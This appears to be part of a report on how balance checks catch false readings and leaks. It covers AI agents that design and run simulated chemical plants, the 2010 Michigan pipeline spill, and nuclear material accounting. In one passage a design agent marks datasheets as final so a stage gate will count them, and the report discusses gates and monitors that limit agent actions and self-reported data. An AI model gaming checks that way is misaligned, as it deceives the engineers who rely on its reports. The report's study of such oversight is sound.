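Data reconciliation adjusts the readings as little as possible until the balances close. *A nested loop for simultaneous model topology screening, parameters estimation, and identification* (2022) describes it as a constrained least-squares problem. For readings y₁ … yₙ with standard deviations σ₁ … σₙ, the computer finds the values x₁ … xₙ that

minimise Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²/σᵢ², subject to the mass and energy balances.

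State estimation on a power grid minimises the same kind of sum, but it searches for voltages and angles. Reconciliation adjusts the readings themselves.

Suppose a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, has one feed and three products. The feed meter reads 100 tonnes per hour with a standard deviation of 2. The product meters read 41.5, 31 and 24, each with a standard deviation of 1. The products add up to 96.5, which leaves a gap of 3.5 tonnes per hour. With a single balance, the best solution divides the gap among the readings in proportion to their variances, so four sevenths goes to the feed reading and one seventh to each product reading.

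| Stream | σ | Reading | Reconciled | Reading with a false bottom meter | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 2 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| Top product | 1 | 41.5 | 42 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Side product | 1 | 31 | 31.5 | 31 | 33 |
| Bottom product | 1 | 24 | 24.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Gap | | 3.5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

With the original readings the minimised sum is 1.75, well below the chi-square threshold of 6.63 for a 1% false-alarm rate. If the bottom meter reads 13.5, the sum rises to 28 and the alarm sounds. A gross error is an error too large to be noise, and engineers often find one by looking for the reading that needs too large an adjustment.

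Here that rule flags the wrong meter. Reconciliation gives the feed meter most of the correction because it is the least accurate of the four. The correction changes the feed reading by four of its standard deviations and each product reading by two of its own, so a limit of three flags only the feed meter. The normalised residuals that grid operators use are 5.3 for all four meters, so one balance again cannot show which reading is false.

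A second balance, on a single compound, can show which meter is false. Suppose the heaviest compound makes up 25% of the feed and all of it leaves, almost pure, at the bottom. The feed then carries 25 tonnes per hour of the compound, but the bottom meter shows a total flow of only 13.5. If the feed meter were the false one, the true feed would be 86 tonnes per hour, which would still carry 21.5 of the compound. Only a false bottom reading explains both gaps.

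*Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) points out that reconciliation assumes the readings have no systematic errors, and that these errors bias the reconciled values. An operator therefore has to remove gross errors before trusting the result. Heat loss, a change in the amount held in a vessel, or a laboratory sample taken at a different time can upset the balances even when every meter is right, as can leaks and unrecorded pipes.

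Reconciled values always balance, even when the raw readings are false. If an agent reports only the reconciled figures, a second balance check will pass too. The evidence of a false reading is in the size of the adjustments, so operators need to keep the raw readings.

### What a chemical reaction changes

A chemical reaction conserves total mass and the number of atoms of each element, but not the amount of each compound. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a plant that turns isopropanol, a common solvent, into acetone and hydrogen. The reactor takes in 100 kilomoles of isopropanol an hour (a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules) and converts 70% of it. That leaves 30 kilomoles of isopropanol and makes 70 each of acetone and hydrogen.

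The number of molecules rises from 100 kilomoles to 170, but the total mass stays at 6.01 tonnes, which leaves as 1.80 tonnes of isopropanol, 4.07 of acetone and 0.14 of hydrogen. The atoms balance as well. Each molecule of isopropanol or acetone contains three carbon atoms, so 300 kilomoles of carbon enter, and 210 leave in the acetone and 90 in the remaining isopropanol.

A balance for acetone alone needs an extra term for the amount the reaction makes. In the simulation, that amount comes from a component equation that depends on temperature and catalyst activity. But the reaction makes one molecule of hydrogen for every molecule of acetone, so a meter on the hydrogen vent can check a claimed acetone output without that equation. The heat the reaction absorbs, about 1.3 megawatts at this rate, gives a rougher check. Both checks assume that no other reaction takes place.

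### Designs that balance but cannot work

A plant that exists only as a design has no meters, so a balance can test only the designer's figures. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) includes balances as one of four layers of automated checks. The other three cover file format, consistency between files, and safety requirements. Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect verification to limit the speed of agentic engineering, because agents can propose designs faster than anyone can check them.

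As at the pipe junction, a mass balance fixes the total that leaves a separator but not how the separator divides it. If an agent writes that a column sends all of one compound to the top and all of another to the bottom, the flows add up even if no column could do this.

*Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that designed separation processes at the chemical company BASF. One agent planned the process and calculated the flows, mostly assuming perfect separations. The other built the plan in BASF's simulator, which also models how the mixtures boil. The two sets of flows mostly agreed well. For a mixture of acetone and chloroform, however, the planning agent calculated a recycle flow of about twice the feed, while the simulation gave more than three times the feed.

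The agents failed on some harder mixtures. For a mixture of propanol, benzene and toluene, the planning agent proposed drawing off pure toluene at the bottom of a column and leaving none at the top, which the mixture's boiling behaviour rules out. The agent that ran the simulator could not handle such a plan or one whose balance did not close. It could have sent the plan back, but the researchers barely used that option.

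Schäfer and colleagues hid the names of the compounds so that the agents could not copy a known process. Asked to choose a substance to help separate water from dioxane, the planning agent picked benzene over dimethyl carbonate because benzene separates from water more cleanly. Benzene causes cancer, but the agent could not consider hazards, though it might have done so if it had known the names. A design can therefore satisfy both the balances and the thermodynamics without anyone having considered toxicity.

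A simulation that runs may still describe the wrong plant. *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of seven AI roles that turns written requests into process simulations, with fixed software gates that check physical consistency, among other things. The system completed every required stage for 91.5% of 82 test requests, and its connections between units matched the reference design with an F1 score of 0.782. One rival arrangement completed 76.8% of the requests but scored 0.289 on connections. Some mismatches may be valid alternatives, since several designs can meet the same request, but a completed run is weak evidence that the agent built what the engineer asked for.

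### Faults planted in the design of an ammonia plant

*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such checks and presents an open-source platform for AI agents that design plants. The platform keeps a plant's simulation, drawings, equipment lists and safety studies as linked files and checks them against 466 rules. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 used it to produce a preliminary design for a 1,500-tonne-a-day ammonia plant, for $224 in model fees. The check of the finished files returned no errors and 268 warnings.

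Schweidtmann then planted faults in copies of the files, one at a time, and ran the checks. A fault counted as identified only if a message named what was wrong. A message that a file had changed or a result was out of date did not count.

| Planted faults | Number | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Written to trigger known rules | 19 | 19 |
| Written by an agent that had not seen the rules | 12 | 4 |
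| Implausible values that agree with each other | 4 | 0 |

The 19 out of 19 result shows that the rules work as written. The set of 12 is a better guide to unexpected errors. The checks identified four of its faults: a mistyped valve label, a vessel placed on top of another, a risk rating edited by hand, and an emergency trip that shared its instrument with the controller it was meant to guard against. Five others produced only a general notice of change, and three produced nothing. With so few faults, the true detection rate could be from about 10% to 65%.

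Several of the missed faults were dangerous. One set a relief valve to open only above its vessel's design pressure. Another specified plain carbon steel, which can turn brittle in the cold, for a drum at −33 °C. A third made a valve open instead of close when it loses power or air, which could send high-pressure gas into equipment built for lower pressure. None of these changes affects a mass balance. The choice of steel for the drum, for example, doesn't change how much ammonia flows through it.

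Balances did not find any of the four faults that the checks identified. Only one of the 35 planted faults, a 5% increase in one stream's flow, directly broke a mass balance, and the balance rule caught it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well balances detect false flows, but it shows that many serious design errors do not involve flows.

One of the four implausible values resembles coordinated falsification. Schweidtmann lowered the design pressure of the ammonia separator from 161 to 100 bar in both the equipment list and the datasheet, although the vessel operates at about 147 bar. The two files still agreed, so the consistency rules produced only change notices. Comparing either figure with the operating pressure would have revealed the error.

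The original design also lacked some comparisons. A furnace's datasheet gives its heat duty as 68,616 kilowatts, while the flowsheet gives 69,829, and no rule compares the two. The platform required mass balances to close but only reported gaps in the energy balances, and it could not evaluate the energy balance of the whole plant. For eight process steps, the agents had specified some or all of the conversions or separations instead of predicting them. Carbon dioxide removal was one of these steps, so its balance would close for any removal rate the agents specified.

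In another experiment, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. It increased the feeds, reran the simulation at 1,799 tonnes a day and updated the costs and heat duties. The balances closed and the checks found no errors, but the pipes and most vessels were still sized for 1,500 tonnes. By the agent's own estimate, 36 pipes would carry fluid faster than their design speed. The checks missed this because no rule compares a flow with the size of its pipe. The agent reported all this and said that it would not trust its cost figures, so its report revealed more than the checks did.

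During the original design, reviewing agents also sent the work back 13 times. They found problems that balances cannot reveal, such as the use of heat-transfer figures for gas near atmospheric pressure in a section at 150 bar. A reviewer also caught a design agent that had marked datasheets as final so that a stage gate would count them. But the reviewers ran the same model as the designers, and Schweidtmann and Demeyer do not regard such a reviewer as truly independent. No independent engineer has reviewed the design.

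Operators of a real plant built to this design would have to rely on meters far less precise than a simulation. In the simulated design, 0.9% more air lowers the ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen entering the ammonia reactor from 2.99 to 1.80 and increases the flow around the recycle loop by a third. A meter as noisy as the feed meter in the column example could not reliably show a 0.9% change. But the surplus nitrogen builds up in the loop, so a meter or gas analyser there would reveal it, much as a tank's level reveals a small error that repeats every second.

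### Agents that respond to faults in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz tested agents that operate a plant instead of designing one. Their simulated acetone plant has a reactor, a distillation column, ordinary automatic controllers and eleven protective interlocks, which act when a limit is crossed and cannot be overridden by the agents. They ran 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and a biased pressure sensor. Without an agent, the plant ended up stopping in 18 of the 20.

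The researchers used balances to audit the simulator. Their 178 automated tests include checks that total mass balances while feeds change, liquids leak or flows stop, and that individual compounds balance in steady operation. The published flows allow a rough check of the acetone balance. The column's top product of 73.2 kilomoles an hour is 94.2% acetone, and its bottom product of 26.8 kilomoles an hour is 4.0% acetone. Together they contain about 70 kilomoles of acetone an hour, which matches the amount the reactor makes. The audit also found a temporary discrepancy of less than 1% of the acetone in stock, which occurs because the model does not track the composition of the vapour in the condenser. Vyas and Mercangöz say that the tests support the model's numerical consistency but do not show that it matches an industrial plant.

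When something goes wrong, a language model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or lowering the feed. A validation step then decides whether to carry them out. The study compared five arrangements:

- no validation, beyond confirming that the commands are valid and within range;
- a second call to the same language model, which judges the proposal;
- a digital twin, which simulates the next 30 minutes;
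- fixed rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure;
- the same rules with a 30-minute simulation added.

Under the rules, only trusted plant data counts as evidence. A language model's diagnosis is an untrusted hypothesis, so an agent cannot justify an action with its own claim. None of the five arrangements tests whether the meter readings satisfy a mass balance.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

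| Language model | No validation | Model as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Without validation, three of the four models cut the stops from 18 to 7 when they decided only at new events. Validation helped more when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, and the rules helped the smallest model, Llama, most. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The rules are also far from complete, since they blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals from a test agent.

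An action can be physically consistent and still harmful. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column began to leak 100 kilomoles an hour. About 153 kilomoles an hour normally condense into the drum, and 80 of these return to the column. The leak and the return flow together remove 180, so the drum empties even if the plant stops drawing off product. An agent without validation lowered the drum's target level, which drew off still more liquid. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent.

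With the digital twin, the agent instead reduced the feed and the return flow, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. The twin consists largely of balance equations, so all its predictions conserve mass, including those that end in a shutdown. The twin helped because it compared the predicted drum level with a safety limit.

The twin would have a harder task in a real plant. In these tests, it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the true conditions, even when a sensor gave a false reading. Its predictions therefore could not suffer from the failure that Xia studied, in which an agent and its safety gate share false data. In a separate test, a statistical monitor that had learned how the plant's readings normally vary together confirmed within a minute that the pressure reading was false.

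The simulation also paused while the agents decided. With Mistral and the digital twin, decisions took 405 seconds on average, or nearly seven minutes. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops in about seven minutes, so a decision that slow would probably have come too late on a running plant.

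## An oil pipeline: the 2010 Michigan spill and the alarms that were explained away

A balance check can raise an alarm, but someone still has to interpret it. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in July 2010, software that compared the oil entering and leaving the line raised an alarm within five minutes. Nobody had falsified any data, but the control room staff attributed the alarm to a harmless cause and later restarted the pumps twice.

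### How a pipeline balance finds a leak

Some leak detection systems simply compare the volume metered into a pipeline with the volume metered out, while others simulate the flow, as Hernandez (2025), in *Leak Detection & Computational Pipeline Monitoring (CPM)*, explains. The full balance is

volume lost = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume the pipe holds.

No meter measures the last term. Software has to calculate it from the pressure and temperature along the line, because oil shrinks under pressure and expands when it warms.

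A small error in this calculation can look like a large leak. The pipeline that burst, Line 6B, was 30 inches (76 cm) wide and ran 293 miles from Indiana to Ontario, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). A pipe that size holds about 55 million gallons, and Line 6B carried about 500,000 gallons an hour. Crude oil expands by roughly 0.05% per degree Fahrenheit, so if the calculated average temperature drifted by one degree, the balance would be off by about 27,000 gallons, or more than three minutes of flow. A constant temperature error would cancel out, because the balance uses only the change in the pipe's contents.

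When the line runs steadily, its contents hardly change and the balance is fairly reliable. Starting or stopping the pumps upsets the balance. The flow changes at the pump immediately, but a distant meter records the change only after a pressure wave arrives, which can take several minutes on a line this long. Until then, inflow and outflow differ even if nothing is leaking.

Low pressure also causes column separation, in which some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. The software assumes that the pipe is full of liquid, so it can no longer calculate the contents correctly. When the pumps restart, oil fills the gap before it reaches the far end, and the balance shows a loss. A rupture also drains the pipe and leaves a gap, so the two can look the same at first. But a vapour gap has a limited size, so if the pumps keep running, it fills and the pressure beyond it recovers,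 whereas a ruptured pipe keeps losing oil.

### The first alarm

The Canadian company Enbridge ran Line 6B from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. Its balance software raised 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms. The longer periods were used for smaller leaks because small losses add up over time, as in the cumulative tests on water tanks. An analyst in the control room, a job Enbridge had created in 2008, interpreted the alarms.

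On 25 July 2010, staff began a planned ten-hour shutdown of the pipeline at 5:55 p.m. Eastern time. At 5:58 the pipe tore open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Pressure alarms appeared at once, the Marshall pumping station shut down automatically, and by 6:03 there was also a 5-minute balance alarm. Two minutes later, the analyst told the operator on duty that column separation had caused the balance alarm.

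The alarm soon cleared by itself, as it did after every shutdown, because the flow through the meters stops whether or not the pipe is leaking. The operators told investigators that once the alarm cleared, they stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, although the pressure there stayed at zero all night.

Enbridge's procedures listed a sudden pressure drop, a station shutdown and a balance alarm as signs of a leak. When three such signs appeared, staff had to stop the line immediately and notify field staff. Nobody notified field staff, which was the step that could have helped, since the line was already stopping.

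### Two restarts

Enbridge did not require a written record of the alarm, and the night shift took over without one. The shift lead and the operator who later restarted the line both said no one had told them about the alarm.

The operator restarted Line 6B at 4:04 a.m., and a balance alarm appeared at 4:12. A second analyst also blamed column separation. This analyst then realised that the software had the wrong pressures for another station, where staff had closed the valves for an inspection, and so had another reason to distrust the alarm. Both analysts reached the same wrong conclusion, although the first had no experience of operating pipelines and the second had more than 20 years' experience.

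Enbridge required staff to shut down the line if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The company had adopted this limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its control room also blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. But in 2010 the shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the gap, and estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes.

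The pumps ran for 59 minutes. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart, less than a fifth of an hour's flow. Another Enbridge procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking."

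By then the evidence clearly favoured a leak:

| Evidence | Expected with a vapour gap | Expected with a rupture | First restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More oil enters than leaves | Until the gap fills, after about 20 minutes | For as long as the pumps run | Still true after 59 minutes |
| Pressure just beyond Marshall | Recovers as the gap fills | Stays low | Never above 3 pounds per square inch |
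| Terrain | Usually hilly | Any | Nearly flat |

The 20-minute estimate was in effect a test of the innocent explanation, column separation. The explanation failed, but staff concluded instead that the column separation must be severe. At 6:35 the analyst told the shift lead and the on-call supervisor that the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since the same software had indicated the column separation. The supervisor advised them to try again.

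The second restart, from 7:20 to 7:52, produced more alarms and almost no pressure. Together, the two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) released. If staff had stopped pumping at 4:22, ten minutes after the first alarm of the morning, and not restarted, the spill would probably have been about a third of its actual size.

### The call from outside

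People near Marshall had noticed the spill the previous evening. At 9:25 p.m., the first caller to the emergency number reported a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters found nothing, but they were using a gas detector that probably could not have detected the oil unless it was very close. Seven more people called over the next 14 hours, and dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated.

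None of these reports reached Edmonton. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line near Marshall. The manager saw no need, saying "We haven't had any phone calls". He was willing to let the control room start the line a third time. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called to report oil in a creek. Staff began closing valves within a minute, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

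By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. About 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, but no one had died.

The NTSB traced the rupture to cracks and corrosion that Enbridge had failed to repair. It attributed the long delay to inadequate training. It found that staff had taken the absence of outside calls as evidence that the pipe was intact, had given more weight to the analyst's interpretation than to more reliable signs such as zero pressure, and had grown used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

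The analyst had no authority over the operators but became the team's leader in practice. Enbridge instructed analysts to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and to leave the decision to the operator. But the operators expected the analyst to declare each alarm valid or false, so each side could rely on the other to rule out a leak. Staff blamed the software for alarms caused by a burst pipe, whereas in the 2003 blackout a mismatch had come from an error in the model.

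### How often leak alarms are right

Balance alarms at Enbridge often went off when there was no leak. In 2010 its analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about these alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst said that column separation typically accounted for three calls out of five. Alarms without a leak were so common that staff could easily assume the next one did not mean a leak either.

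Those figures cover Enbridge's whole network. On Line 6B, staff had blamed column separation for only three balance alarms in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. The operators accepted the explanation without checking this history, so they treated column separation as common on a line where it was rare.

The best-known figures on leak detection come from *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), which was written for the US pipeline regulator and used incident reports from January 2010 to July 2012. *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (Frosch, 2012) reports that the study found control rooms identified 17% of leaks from hazardous liquid pipelines, 16% of those from gas transmission lines, and less than 1% of those from the local pipes that supply homes and businesses. Members of the public were more likely than control rooms to identify a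 leak, as were the companies' own air patrols and ground crews, according to *Pipeline Leak Detection Systems Faulty, Report Says* (PI Process Instrumentation).

These percentages do not measure how well the software works. The Marshall spill falls within the study period and presumably counts as one that an outsider found, although the balance alarm had sounded within minutes. Many leaks are also too small to stand out from the errors in a balance. Two oil industry associations, commenting on a draft, objected that the study had not examined each incident closely enough to tell whether a detection system would have reduced the harm (API/AOPL, 2012).

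Shaw and colleagues describe leak detection as a combination of people, procedures and technology, and found many incidents in which only one of the three was weak. An earlier NTSB study examined 13 accidents on liquid pipelines between 1992 and 2004, and found that in ten of them some aspect of the control system made the outcome worse. The main problem was a delay between recognising a leak and acting on it.

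### What Enbridge and the regulators changed

In July 2012 the US regulator proposed a penalty of about $3.7 million for 24 violations, including the failure to follow the shutdown procedures. Enbridge installed more flow meters on Line 6B, so that the balance was calculated over shorter sections, and banned staff from overriding approved procedures. It also doubled the number of people working on leak detection and pipeline control, according to the Canadian regulator, the National Energy Board (2013). The board reported that control room staff had since detected two other large leaks in acceptable time and shut down the lines immediately, though two cases are too few to establish a detection rate.

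The most relevant changes in Enbridge's (2022) progress report, which a legal settlement with the US government required, concern how staff may dismiss an alarm. A leak detection analyst checks whether the software is working properly, while the operator and a senior technical adviser investigate the alarm independently. If they cannot rule out a leak within ten minutes, the operator must stop the line and close its valves without consulting anyone else. Staff may not clear an alarm by making a one-time adjustment to the software or its inputs, and each new shift must review earlier alarms.

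Staff can no longer clear an alarm on the grounds of column separation alone. On a running line, they must find the cause of the separation, account for the missing oil and rule out a leak within the ten minutes. If the gap formed during or after a shutdown, they must calculate how long it will take to fill, and they must get approval before restarting. If the gap has not filled in the calculated time, the operator must stop the line and investigate. The night shift in 2010 had made such an estimate, but nothing forced them to abandon their explanation when the time ran out.

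Enbridge reported no breaches of the ten-minute rule between May and November 2021. An independent third party monitors the company's compliance with the settlement.

The new rules apply only when an alarm sounds. Enbridge added an alarm that sounds when the oil missing over any 24 hours exceeds 3% of the volume pumped, or a lower limit where tests support one. On a line as busy as Line 6B, 3% is about 360,000 gallons a day. Detecting smaller leaks still requires people or instruments outside the pipe. In August 2021, a scheduled environmental inspection, not an alarm, revealed a leak of one barrel (42 gallons) on another line.

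### What an automated operator would need

An alarm protects a pipeline only if the operator must test an innocent explanation before continuing. Software that runs the pumps should therefore state in advance what the explanation predicts, such as pressure returning within 20 minutes, and stop if the prediction fails. The software that proposes the explanation should not be able to extend the deadline or clear the alarm. An AI agent could blame almost any imbalance after a restart on column separation, so its diagnosis should count only as a hypothesis, as under the rules for the simulated acetone plant.

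At Marshall, a person sent to the site could have settled the question. An automated operator would therefore need a way to request an inspection and would have to keep the line shut until it received the result. It should not treat a lack of calls from the public as evidence that nothing is wrong.

A strict rule has a drawback, because stopping a line can cause column separation and set off another alarm at the next start. The National Energy Board advised Enbridge to look for ways of shutting down that leave fewer gaps, and to have separate procedures for ruptures and gradual leaks. Fewer false alarms would make the rule less disruptive to follow and reduce the temptation to relax the software's limits, as Enbridge's staff had done.

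## Nuclear material: accounts kept by the party under inspection

Nobody had falsified the meters at Marshall, but nuclear inspectors have to allow for false data from the plants they check. The operator of a plutonium plant weighs the material, keeps the books and reports the totals, and the operator's government may want some of the plutonium for a weapon. An AI agent that forwards its own telemetry would likewise supply the data used to check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks these nuclear accounts, made its first field inspection in 1962. Its checks are probably the longest-running use of a conservation law against a party that supplies its own data and may wish to deceive.

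### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors divide a plant into areas where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator also measures the stock inside. The balance for the period between two stocktakings is

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The part in brackets is the stock the books show should be there. Receipts and shipments here include every other gain and loss (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). Plutonium is not strictly conserved, because reactors make it and it decays, with one isotope halving every 14 years. The balance needs terms for both processes, just as the acetone balance needed one for the reaction.

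When the material is in sealed items such as fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Liquids and powders have to be measured, so some MUF is normal.

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg, ships 650 kg and measures 247 kg at the end. According to the books, 250 kg should remain, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. If the four measurements have standard deviations of 2, 4, 4 and 2.5 kg and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of MUF is √(4 + 16 + 16 + 6.25) = 6.5 kg. A gap of 3 kg is therefore within normal measurement error.

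Inspectors usually set the alarm limit at two or three standard deviations. If a further 8 kg had disappeared from this plant, MUF would be 11 kg, which is still inside the narrower limit of 13 kg. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

### Why large plants are harder to check

The spread in the example is a little under 1% of the plutonium received. The IAEA expects a spread of about 1% at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract the plutonium, and 0.5% at plants that make plutonium fuel. These figures come from operating experience in the 1970s. The spread in kilograms grows with the size of the plant while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, so the loss of that amount is harder to detect at a larger plant.

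A test for losses with a 5% false-alarm rate raises the alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. To be caught 95% of the time, a loss has to be twice that, or 3.29 standard deviations. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year with 1% uncertainty, the standard deviation is 80 kg, so the loss has to reach 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

| Plutonium handled per balance | Standard deviation of MUF at 1% | Loss caught 95% of the time | Chance of catching a loss of 8 kg |
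|---|---|---|---|
| 250 kg | 2.5 kg | 8 kg | 94% |
| 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 33% |
| 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 66 kg | 11% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |

At the largest plant, losing 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, a loss would have to be about 370 kg to be detected. At the 5% false-alarm rate, halving the measurement uncertainty would halve the detectable loss, but only to about 130 kg.

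Critics have made this point for decades. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* credits a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT with explaining the problem simply, and attributes the problem to political as well as technical obstacles.

### Shorter balance periods

An annual balance is also too slow. According to *Unsafeguardable*, the IAEA aims to detect the removal of separated plutonium within one month, because a state that had finished its other preparations could turn the material into weapon parts within weeks.

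Closing the balance every month would help with both problems. The plant that handles 8 tonnes a year handles 667 kg a month, so the second row of the table applies. To catch a sudden loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would have to close a balance about every eleven days. However, if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, monthly tests would raise one every 20 months on average, compared with every 20 years for annual tests.

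These figures leave out errors in measuring the stock, and an operator cannot empty the tanks and pipes of a working plant every eleven days. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator instead keeps a running record of the stock and its changes and shares it with the IAEA, along with the uncertainty of each measurement. If the contents of a piece of equipment cannot be measured, the operator estimates them.

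Those estimates can undo much of the gain. Suppose the equipment holds 300 kg and the estimate has a standard deviation of 5%, or 15 kg. With independent errors of this size at the start and end of the month, the standard deviation of the monthly MUF rises from 6.7 kg to about 22 kg, and the loss caught 95% of the time rises from 22 kg to 73 kg. Estimating the same way every time helps, because an error that is the same at both ends cancels out.

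Slow removal is harder to detect. Taking 8 kg over a year means taking 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly spread. If an inspector adds up the twelve monthly balances, much as the cumulative test does for a water tank, the sum is just the annual balance, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and the stocks in between cancel.

The uncertainty of that sum depends on the kind of error. Unrelated monthly errors partly cancel, and the sum would have a spread of 23 kg. If the error is the same every month, for example because of a faulty calibration, it adds up to the full 80 kg, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Real plants have both kinds of error. But a constant error affects every month equally, so changes in MUF are easier to notice, and the IAEA examines trends in MUF as well as its size.

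### The leak at THORP

In 2005 the accounts revealed a loss that nobody was trying to hide. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and sent the solution to two accountancy tanks, where the operator weighed and sampled it to measure its uranium and plutonium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), written by engineers from the operating company and its US affiliate, describes how staff compared the measured amount with the amount expected from the fuel's history in the reactor. The gap between the two is called the shipper-receiver difference.

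On 20 April 2005 a camera showed 83,000 litres of the solution on the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. The solution contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. No one was hurt and nothing escaped from the cell. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the leak had begun before 28 August 2004, so it had gone unnoticed for almost eight months or longer.

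The accounts had shown signs of the leak from early on. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. In July and August 2004 the shipper-receiver difference was slightly outside its normal range, which did not worry the staff responsible. The pipe probably broke badly around 15 January 2005. In March the discrepancy was large, but staff put it down to an error in a complex calculation. Another calculation in April confirmed that about 19 tonnes of uranium had gone missing over three processing campaigns, and managers ordered the camera inspection.

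The plant had faster ways to detect the leak. Samples taken from the bottom of the cell in November and February contained uranium, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on the results. The gauge that should have detected liquid there had raised more than 100 false alarms in nine months, and staff had investigated two of them. It showed a normal level when the camera found the leak. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the gauge's reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres after a remote reset.

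The control system also recorded how much liquid left one tank and how much reached the next. Investigators later found a growing gap between the two amounts, but operators did not routinely look at these records. Burrows and colleagues add that operators could have noticed the gap only once the leak was large.

Staff thought a modern plant with welded pipes was so unlikely to leak that the missing uranium had to be a paperwork error. As at Marshall, they questioned the calculation before suspecting a leak. Yet an earlier leak at THORP, in 1998, had also gone unnoticed for years.

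The accounting contributed to the break. The accountancy tanks hung from load cells, which weighed them but left them free to swing. From 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer and at lower fill levels to test whether this made the measurements more accurate. The extra movement eventually cracked the feed pipe. Designers had removed the blocks that would have held the tanks still, so stirring had to be limited, but the operating instructions did not stress the limits.

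Nuclear Engineering International reports that the investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive led to a prosecution and fines of £500,000. For safeguards, the delay is the worrying part. The IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, were continuously present at the plant, but the discovery came from the operator's own calculation. A theft of the same size would have produced the same discrepancy, and staff would presumably have explained it away just as easily.

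### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

A balance can also fail when the missing material has never left the plant. Powder settles inside equipment and deposits form on pipe walls, and some of this material stays there until workers dismantle the plant. The IAEA calls it hold-up. If the operator leaves it out of the closing stock, it appears in MUF just as a theft would.

In 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The Nuclear Control Institute, a US pressure group, asked the State Department to seek the plant's closure, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. Japan's Science and Technology Agency then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes a spokesman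 for the operator as saying "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck".

Including hold-up in the stock closes the balance but makes it less reliable. The IAEA notes that operators mostly estimate hold-up from models of the equipment, and that these estimates have larger errors than ordinary measurements. An estimate too high could hide a real loss, and one too low could suggest a theft that never happened. The agency therefore wants operators to remove as much hold-up as possible from the equipment before they take stock.

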